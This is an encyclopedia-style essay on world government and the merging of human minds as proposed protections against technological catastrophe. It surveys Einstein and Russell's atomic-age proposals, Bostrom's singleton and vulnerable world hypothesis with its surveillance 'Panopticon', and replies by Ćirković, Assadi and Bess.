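# World government and the merging of human minds as protection against technological catastrophe

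## What is proposed and where the ideas came from

World government and the merging of human minds are two proposals for protecting humanity from catastrophes caused by its own inventions, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. A world government would decide which technologies people may develop and how they may use them. Some future technique would also link human minds so closely that nobody would still want to misuse an invention.

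Hardly anyone defends both world government and the merging of minds as protection against technological catastrophe. For most of their history, the two ideas came from different writers. Most who want a world government to help humanity survive don't propose merging minds, and most who look forward to merged minds have other reasons, such as immortality or closer intimacy.

### One authority over the world

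A world government is a single political authority with power to make and enforce law over all states and people. None has ever existed. In *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hand all their military strength to a new common government. Global governance is a much looser term for any arrangement, however weak, that settles worldwide problems. The United Nations is one example. Its members negotiate and sometimes act together, but each keeps its own army.

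In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines his term "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

Under that definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody was able to thwart. The machine best shows how a singleton differs from a world government, because it might have no officials or courts. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. He also allows for a singleton without a centre, such as a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people keep the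 code and can tell who else does, the holdouts have a selfish reason to adopt it too. The code then counts as a singleton if it prescribes enough to coordinate action across the whole world.

A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A young world government that its members could still break up by force presumably would not be one either. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reproduces a 1947 passage in which Einstein saw the danger of a breakup, wanted to forbid secession, and named civil war as one of the risks.

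Bostrom groups such different things under one word because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. Having no rivals, a singleton could settle these problems by its own decision. In an arms race, the standard example, every state might prefer that nobody build the weapon, but none dares to be the only one that abstains. Bostrom also includes a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, and a single state or group that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.

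The same absence of rivals is also the main danger. When a state goes bad today, competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours give its reformers an example to cite. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, because there would be no other states. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. This would be a case of what is now usually called lock-in, in which nobody inside or outside the regime can change it or its values.

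He nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He is extrapolating from the history of one planet, and he treats the question as open. He notes that wider use of cryptography might make a centralised singleton harder to form.

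One of Bostrom's routes to a singleton connects world government with the merging of minds. If all sufficiently advanced individuals came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as a single agency, and nobody would need to govern. Joining everyone's minds would be a far more drastic way to reach the same condition, so pairing the two ideas is less arbitrary than it looks.

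### Several minds as one

A merged mind consists of two or more human minds linked so closely that they form an additional agent. Many writers call this a "hivemind", and the popular image is the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb other species by force. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen, argues that such a society could be desirable and offers the most careful definitions available.

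In their broad sense, a hivemind exists wherever individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance. Couples, teams and companies can qualify, so most people already belong to several. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They have no moral value of their own, and nobody could recover them as separate agents. Danaher and Petersen doubt that any sharp line runs between the two senses, and they measure the distance on two scales:

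- **Rational unity** is the degree to which a group shares beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, and so acts as one agent.
- **Phenomenal unity** (they write "phenomenological") is the degree to which several people share one stream of experience, in that they see, hear or feel the same thing.

A group's position on either scale depends on how much its members share and for how long. A group can also be high on one scale and low on the other. A well-drilled surgical team has a good deal of rational unity for an afternoon but no shared sensations. Two people who felt the same toothache would share a sensation but could still disagree about whether to see a dentist.

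For protection against misuse, rational unity is surely the scale that matters. A saboteur who felt his victims' pain but kept his own aims might be more reluctant, but he would still be a saboteur. The number of people who merge also matters. Danaher and Petersen call any merging of two or more people a "society", which is reasonable when the question is whether merging is good for those who do it. But a merged mind of a million people offers no protection against the billions outside it.

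A brain-to-brain interface, which reads signals from one brain and delivers them to another, is also different from a brain-computer interface, which connects one brain to a device so that, for example, a paralysed patient can move a cursor. A brain-computer interface makes its user more capable but leaves his intentions as private as before, so it would not protect others from a dangerous user and could make him more dangerous.

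Merging human minds with each other and merging them with machines would use some of the same hardware. Danaher and Petersen list Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, among the projects pursuing direct communication between brains. They also describe a proposed "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would link people by joining smoothly with two or more brains at once. Whether a device merges minds depends on whether the people it connects come to share their thinking, not on how much computing it does.

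### The atomic bomb and the case for world government

People, including Einstein, had argued for a world government long before 1945. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* describes his post-war campaign as the revival of an earlier idea. The atomic bomb made the idea more urgent and gave the proposed government something specific to control.

Bertrand Russell began writing *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) three days after Hiroshima, and the news from Nagasaki reached him partway through. He reasoned that the American monopoly on atomic bombs would not last, because Russia and the British Empire would soon start making their own. A war with atomic bombs on both sides would then wipe out the large cities, the laboratories and the centres of government, and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. "Either war or civilization must end",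 he concluded. To end war, an international authority would need the sole power to make the bombs, control of all uranium, and enough armed force to guard both.

Russell's scheme is narrower than the phrase "world government" suggests. His authority would control one weapon by controlling one scarce ore, and it would not regulate invention in general.

Russell did not expect anyone to adopt the plan, which he called Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its arms. He turned to a less attractive one, in which America would use its temporary lead to force disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary. He thought Washington too scrupulous to try. Commentators have argued ever since about how seriously he meant such proposals. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed the record and found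 that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war in the early post-war years.

In a London lecture in December 1947, Russell explained more clearly why lesser measures would fail. According to The Spectator (1947), he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile. He believed international inspection, as proposed in the Lilienthal report, the basis for America's Baruch Plan for atomic energy, might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime. But once a war had begun, he thought, only a world government with a monopoly of force could stop them. The title of his speech a decade later, *Only World Government Can Prevent the War Nobody Can Win* (Russell, 1958), shows that he had not changed his mind.

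In a 1945 article, Einstein argued that wars are inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist, and that the atomic bomb had only made them more destructive. (Time's *Einstein on Politics* named the broadcaster Raymond Swing as the article's ghost-writer, so its wording may owe a good deal to him.) Einstein proposed that America offer the secret of the bomb only to a world government. Three negotiators, one from each great power, would write the constitution. The Soviet Union would produce the first draft, to ease its distrust, and smaller nations could join afterwards or stay out. The new government would control all military matters. It could also intervene in any country where a minority oppressed the majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein conceded that a minority ruled the Soviet Union, but exempted it because he held that its internal conditions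 did not threaten peace.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) argued in *The Atomic Issue* that it was not possible to entrust the secret of the bomb to an international commission, because only a fraction of the procedure was secret and physicists had known the principles for decades. This objection weakens Einstein's plan more than Russell's, because a government can guard uranium but not knowledge of physics. Einstein himself admitted that America would not have the secret for very long.

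Both men wanted to govern the bomb because they wanted to govern war. The idea of governing dangerous technology in general came later. Its best-known statement is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the claim that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless policing, global governance or human motives change greatly.

### From the world brain to joined nervous systems

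The other line of thought begins with H. G. Wells. In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) proposed an institution with editors, files and conference rooms that would gather the best existing statements of what is known, revise them continually and send them to every school and library in the world. He wanted nothing that would override the independence of individual thinkers. Tracing the idea to him is therefore somewhat misleading, although his hope for "a sort of cerebrum for humanity", quoted in The Marginalian (2022), sounds like a merged mind.

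Wells wanted a common encyclopaedia partly for safety. He observed that a child with a small bomb could now kill as many men in a moment as an ancient warrior could in a long day's fighting, while the knowledge needed to manage such power was scattered among specialists whom politicians ignored. The encyclopaedia would unite people's minds in a shared picture of reality. On Danaher and Petersen's scales, that is a little rational unity, limited to beliefs, and no phenomenal unity. Wells also expected aviation to lead, through "World Air Control", to a world federation. He therefore had a version of both world government and merged minds, and a protective motive for them, but his version did not involve joining brains.

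Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the idea a religious form. The summaries of his essays in organism.earth's *Global Brain* describe the noosphere, a sphere of conscious thought that arose with human beings as a new phase of life on Earth, and "planetization", the process by which humanity draws together into one. The summaries are a little unclear about how much of the individual survives this process. One describes all humanity merging into a planetized consciousness, but in another he insists that true union differentiates and that people become more themselves as they converge, which would rule out a hivemind in the narrow sense.

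The English novelist Olaf Stapledon wrote more directly about danger. In the foreword to the American edition of his future history *Last and First Men*, Stapledon (1931) warned that man was acquiring "new and dangerous instruments" for controlling his surroundings and his own nature. The book's narrator, one of humanity's last descendants, lives on Neptune some two billion years from now and tells his story to Stapledon by telepathy. In a 1948 lecture, Stapledon described three possible futures: annihilation, a worldwide tyranny, or a new kind of human world in which everyone could develop. In *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, Crawford (2012) infers from this and other works that Stapledon favoured a democratic world government.

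*The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn wrote in October 1989, brings together the ideas of world government and merging human minds. It appears on the Principia Cybernetica Web, and Turchin and Joslyn (1990) also published it in the journal *Kybernetes*. Its central concept is the "metasystem transition", in which separate systems integrate and a new level of control emerges above them, as when single cells became many-celled organisms. They expected human society to continue this process in "width", as existing cultures grew into a world society with a world government, and in "depth", as individual people joined their nervous systems directly and became "human super-beings".

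*The Cybernetic Manifesto* has a different purpose from the joint proposal, though the two are easy to confuse. Turchin and Joslyn wanted immortality and further evolution, and they worried about stagnation. They also insisted that joining must be voluntary, so they concluded that probably only a small part of mankind would join. The rest would live on as "human plankton". Most people would therefore remain outside the merged mind, with their motives and weapons unchanged. A plan for safety would have to include nearly everyone, and it is hard to see how it could do that while keeping joining voluntary.

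### The positions and what divides them

Writers have taken four main positions. Some want a world government that controls dangerous technology but leaves minds as they are. Others want merged minds, usually for the good of those who merge. A few want both, for the sake of survival. A fourth group takes the danger seriously but seeks protection without a single authority, for instance through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

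Five questions divide them, and most were already in dispute in the 1940s.

1. **How dangerous is technology?** Einstein thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity and that civilisation would recover. Russell was gloomier, though reports of his 1947 lecture differ. In The Spectator's account a few Patagonians and Eskimos might survive, while N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War* has him predicting the probable end of all life.
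2. **Can minds be merged, and what would become of the people?** A merger that leaves its members intact may also leave their quarrels intact.
3. **Could anyone found a world government, and would it work?** Einstein believed that three men could write a workable constitution. Russell expected the great powers to refuse.
4. **By what right would it rule?** In Einstein's plan three governments draw up the terms and invite everybody else afterwards.
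5. **Could anyone check its power, or undo it?** Einstein feared the tyranny of a world government and feared another war more. That choice is easier to accept if Crawford is right that no tyranny could last forever, and much harder if Bostrom is right that a singleton might.

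## The case for a world government that steers technology

Russell and Einstein wanted a world authority to control one existing weapon, while Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers inventions that nobody has made yet. He argues that humanity will have no general protection against the worst of them without very thorough surveillance and much stronger global governance. His is the most detailed modern argument for a world authority over technology, although he stops short of recommending one.

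### The urn of inventions and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, because humanity has taken no particular care over which balls it draws. Nobody can put a ball back either, because people will still know how to make a weapon after a state scraps it.

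Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that then. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

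In this "easy nukes" story, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. He and Einstein warn President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The government bans nuclear research and closes university physics departments without explaining why. A few of the dismissed physicists guess the reason and some of those tell others, while scientists abroad work it out independently.

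In the optimistic version, governments try to confiscate the bomb ingredients after a few cities are destroyed. Society can't do without metal, so they seize glass and batteries. They enforce the ban with informers, house raids and constant monitoring, and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors' descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

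The story shows how much the plans of the 1940s relied on nuclear bombs being hard to make. Russell's authority would have controlled the bomb by guarding uranium, but if bombs had been easy to make, there would have been no scarce material to guard. The story is not evidence that an easily made weapon like this is waiting to be found.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

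1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect what all states share, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
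3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers conditions within states. Even a well-run state can't prevent every murder, and he thinks this small failure could become catastrophic if one murderer could kill everyone in a city.

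"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The fall in output would be far deeper and longer than in the Great Depression, when the world economy shrank by an estimated 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

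Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know how bad the alternative must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. Someone who hates surveillance or values living in a sovereign state might still accept a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust.

He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It could be true without civilisation being doomed, because civilisation might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. The word "sufficiently" does not specify how far civilisation would have to move from that condition, which depends on the kind of danger.

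### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what would lead people to use them destructively.

A **Type-1** vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom's example is the easy bomb. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if a single incident does more damage. Bostrom doubts that a small nuclear device would qualify if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build each one, because most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort to make but killed billions after a single release would qualify, because only one group would have to succeed. Devastating civilisation with easy bombs would take hundreds of attackers, each destroying a city, but they would not need to cooperate or know of one another.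 Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,300 people in today's population.

In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, a technology gives a few powerful actors with ordinary motives, usually states, both the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to retaliate after an attack, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive, especially those on submarines. This made striking first much less attractive. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines were easy to track, that one warhead could destroy others over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch. The side that struck first would then have come through fairly well and the side that waited would have lost everything,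 so two governments that preferred peace might still have raced to attack.

In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many people each gain by doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilisation. This can happen without any powerful actor. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures would rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Drivers would contribute to this without intending it, and none could prevent it alone by giving up their car.

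A **Type-0** vulnerability is a hidden risk of accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. In 1954, American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the bomb's yield and not in the one about the atmosphere.

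A Type-0 accident is one that the people in charge would have caused even if they had been fully coordinated, because they honestly but wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom's standard example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle-physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysts give this a negligible chance of happening, and Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in their analysis is a much more likely cause of such a disaster than bad luck. An ignited atmosphere is a less clear example. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first and might have gone ahead even if they had known of a 1 per cent risk, which would make it partly a problem of rivalry, like the first strike.

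### Why restraint and better motives are not enough

Bostrom sees four possible ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technological development, changing human motives so that nobody wants to cause a disaster, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two can offer only limited help.

Stopping technological development altogether would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing, which Bostrom considers unrealistic. If the attempt succeeded, he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

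He is more sympathetic to differential technological development, which would hold back only the dangerous technologies. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the order still matters. A defence should ideally arrive before the weapon it defends against, or failing that, soon after. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could allow bomb material to be produced more cheaply and in a smaller plant. He can't see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. He also wants researchers to consider carefully whether to improve DNA synthesis machines, and would rather have a few closely monitored companies sell synthesis as a service than let anybody buy a machine. For protection, he favours better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

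People often excuse dangerous research by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a scientist usually has some effect on when a discovery arrives. If her work made no difference to the date, it would be a waste of money and she should stop for that reason. And if a technology will threaten the world every month until a defence is ready, delaying it by even one month is worthwhile.

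Bostrom admits that differential development doesn't fit his urn metaphor, because nobody can avoid the black balls if their colour comes as a complete surprise. He therefore adds textures that give some clue to a ball's colour, and elastic bands that tie some balls together, so that drawing one drags out others. But better foresight would not fix the policy's main weakness, which is that attack may always be easier than defence for some technologies. In those cases, differential development could postpone the danger but would offer no protection once the delay ended.

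Changing people's motives looks even less effective against the apocalyptic residual, because in the worst cases one person whose motives hadn't changed could cause the disaster. But Bostrom thinks friendlier feelings between a few great powers could make a first strike much less likely.

He also considers several narrower measures. Censorship can't stop other scientists from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would be useless for a common material like glass. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Caution by the first laboratory to reach a risky technology achieves little if careless laboratories follow.

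### Which dangers need policing and which need governance

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires both remaining measures, preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means surveillance and interception good enough to stop individuals and small groups before they carry out a forbidden act. Global governance, in the strong form he has in mind, deals with states. The table lists what he prescribes for each type.

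| Type and example | Preventive policing | Global governance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0: surprising strangelets | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |
| Type-1: easy nukes | Needed | Needed if some states won't police their own people | Needed if one state's failure could endanger everyone |
| Type-2a: safe first strike | Doesn't solve the problem and might make it worse | Needed | Not normally needed |
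| Type-2b: worse global warming | Not needed for emissions, but may be needed for acts that are harder to observe or control | Needed if some states leave the effort to others | Needed if the acts are hard to regulate and some states won't try |

An engineered pathogen is the clearest case for both surveillance and a world government. If one release could kill billions, every state would have to monitor its people closely enough to prevent it. A country might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country, however well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. An authority above the states would have to overrule that country.

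Better domestic surveillance could be worse than useless against a first strike. Modern states have fought the bloodiest wars in history partly because they were so good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own populations. Limiting global warming doesn't require agents to stop drivers on the road, since emissions build up slowly and a state can penalise polluters afterwards. Bostrom allows that worse Type-2b dangers might sometimes call for heavy surveillance, such as a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing.

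Nothing in the table applies to accidents. A world government could require a longer review before a risky experiment, but in a Type-0 accident, responsible people have by definition already considered the risk and decided to proceed.

The argument for global governance is also close to being true by definition. Bostrom defines global governance as a reliable ability to settle the most serious conflicts of interest between states, then observes that anyone with this ability could easily settle a first-strike crisis. The authority would order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and would send inspectors, or perhaps keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheated. This is much like Russell's plan. Bostrom says little about whether any real institution could have such an ability.

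He also does not show that the institution must be a world government in the usual sense. It would only need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate potential black balls and deal with the worst problems of the global commons. On this argument, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everybody in an emergency.

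### The High-tech Panopticon and its cost

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very thorough policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the programs send the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, request a better view, or send a drone or the police.

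People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other programs and people watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything else such a system could do.

He suggests that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's 8.3 billion people, that would be about 1.16 trillion dollars a year. World output is very roughly 120 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, or 215 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The system would therefore take about 0.97 per cent of output by the first measure, or about 0.54 per cent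 by the second.

The claim holds on both measures, though only just at market prices. It would not have held at market prices when Bostrom published it, because the world then had about 7.7 billion people and an output of some 88 trillion dollars, which puts the cost at about 1.2 per cent of output. He presumably used purchasing-power parity. Market prices are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and computing, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing-power parity is better suited to the wages of local officers.

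Bostrom assumes the 140 dollars as a future price and does not estimate what the tags and stations would actually cost. The system would also take a larger share of output in poor countries than it would worldwide. In a country that produces 1,000 dollars per person per year, it would take 14 per cent. If the poorest countries had to be covered too, richer ones would have to pay for them. Bostrom thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at his price, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, but he gives no figures for this.

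He imagines that people might come to accept it gradually, one convenient device at a time, or that a few disasters might frighten them into it. If easily made bombs had destroyed several cities, he expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. At that threshold, about 99 innocent people would be detained for every plotter. A milder version of the Panopticon would tag only the people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern".

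### Why the institutions would have to come first

An obvious response is that governments can wait to set up surveillance and a world authority until a black ball appears, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If none ever appears, nobody will have given up freedom needlessly.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to negotiate an agreement. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war, and they could have greatly reduced it by scrapping most of their weapons. They would also have saved a great deal of money, as he estimates that the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. Yet several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections and work out the details, and a country that has agreed may change its mind while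 others are still hesitating. He mentions one success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

A dangerous discovery could spread much faster than diplomats can work. In one scenario, a leading laboratory publishes an article, and a popular blogger who wants more readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have days or even hours to respond, but a worldwide monitoring system would take years to build. The system might even have to be working before most people could see the danger.

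He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely. Several independent parties might have to give permission before anyone could switch it on, though he leaves open how well such safeguards would work.

This part of the argument is the hardest to accept for people who aren't already convinced. If the institutions must come first, states would have to give up some of their sovereignty, and citizens much of their privacy, based on a probability that nobody knows how to calculate.

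Bostrom does not reach an overall verdict on surveillance and global governance. He deliberately leaves out most of the objections to them, which he says are well known and may be strong. He claims to have found an additional reason in favour, which other reasons could outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. For now, he thinks it might be prudent to begin with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

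### Directing development instead of policing its results

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied in the same journal, *Global Policy*, with *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that Bostrom's remedies come too late, because all three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what people do with a technology after somebody has invented it. Bostrom's argument treats invention itself as almost a matter of chance. Ćirković thinks it makes more sense to find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there.

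To do this, he proposes a map of possible technologies that shows which ones lead to which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Researchers would then assess the risks of each branch. He compares the task to repairing a car. A good mechanic does not know each of a car's tens of thousands of parts in detail, but he knows roughly how the groups of parts fit together and which of them tend to break. Ćirković points to existing forecasting methods as a start. One of these, which other researchers have applied to the aerospace industry, ranks alternatives by several conflicting criteria and allows for vague or uncertain information.

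Bostrom and Ćirković disagree less than it sounds. Differential technological development is already a policy for directing invention, and Ćirković exaggerates when he writes that Bostrom mentions technology policy only once, since it is the subject of the first policy recommendation in Bostrom's article. Ćirković also describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

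Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say that nobody could draw the map, and he lists experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these examples are also a reason to doubt the map. If leading experts misjudge what is possible in their own fields, the map is likely to be wrong or blank where a surprise would matter most. Rutherford, for example, would have left atomic energy off it. Even an accurate map would be dangerous, because the apocalyptic residual could use it to find destructive technologies.

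Someone would also have to keep every laboratory in every country away from the dangerous branches. Ćirković treats that step as optional for now, but without it a map would not prevent a catastrophe. An authority with the power to do it would still be a world authority over technology. It might be much less intrusive than Bostrom's, since it would watch laboratories and their suppliers instead of everybody. That could work for inventions that need expensive equipment, but it would probably fail against something like the easy bomb, which a clever student could work out at home.

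Ćirković also objects that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual in a similar way. If so, a surveillance system that slid gradually towards totalitarianism would produce more would-be destroyers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. He favours resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people instead.

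The idea is plausible, but a character in a novel is weak evidence for it. Ćirković also cites scholars who have described the nihilism of totalitarian regimes, but he gives no estimate of how many people such regimes have turned into potential mass murderers. Even in the novel, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. The effect would also matter less if the policing worked, since a near-perfect system could stop a thousand plotters as well as a hundred. The danger would probably be greatest while a state was still building the system, when it was oppressive enough to make enemies but not yet able to stop them.

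### A future that nobody chose

A separate argument for world government doesn't depend on a catastrophe. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die. Most people would probably not have chosen this, but nobody had the power to choose anything else for the whole world.

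Something similar could happen again. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, and that compete for work until they lose every trait that doesn't help them compete. He also imagines settlers spreading through space, where those who use resources only for further expansion gradually outcompete the rest. Neither case would necessarily meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because the population and the economy might both be enormous.

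He sees three things that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give a military or economic advantage but have results nobody wants.
- States could coordinate closely enough to do the same without a government above them.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. The sea once protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in this way.

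If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then its probability has a minimum:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is only a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. Assadi recommends no particular numbers, but if each safeguard has, for example, a 50 per cent chance of existing when the earlier ones don't, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the minimum is 0.8 per cent. These figures assume that humanity has not already died out or lost control to AI, so the overall probability would be lower.

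The weak point is the assumption that competition must win if nothing on the list stops it. As Assadi notes, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks hurts their economies, and religions and constitutions have preserved particular choices for centuries. He suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. Most societies are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out inefficient customs. If growth and invention slow, the pressure could return.

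In Assadi's argument, a world government has a broader job than in Bostrom's, because it would have to restrain useful and profitable technologies as well as catastrophic ones, and do so indefinitely. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life. Its leaders would also make the choices about the future, rather than humanity as a whole. Assadi does not recommend creating a world government, because it would increase the risk of global tyranny, and he suggests that coordination between states may be more promising.

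### Two designs for a world authority

Bostrom and Assadi describe what a world authority would have to do but say very little about its form. Two other writers say more about what it could develop from and how it might divide its powers.

In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess names climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI as the four greatest dangers and argues that only worldwide solutions can deal with them. He thinks people underestimate how much of the necessary machinery already exists. A century ago there was only the League of Nations, which was very weak. Now there are many overlapping layers of governance, including the United Nations, the International Criminal Court and regional bodies such as the European Union. On this view, a stronger world authority would continue a process that states have already begun.

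This makes the project look less far-fetched, but the institutions on the list differ greatly in what they can compel their members to do. The European Union can make law that binds its member states, but the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the International Criminal Court. Managing a first-strike crisis would require an authority that could overrule these same three countries, and the institutions created over the past century have not brought the world much closer to having one.

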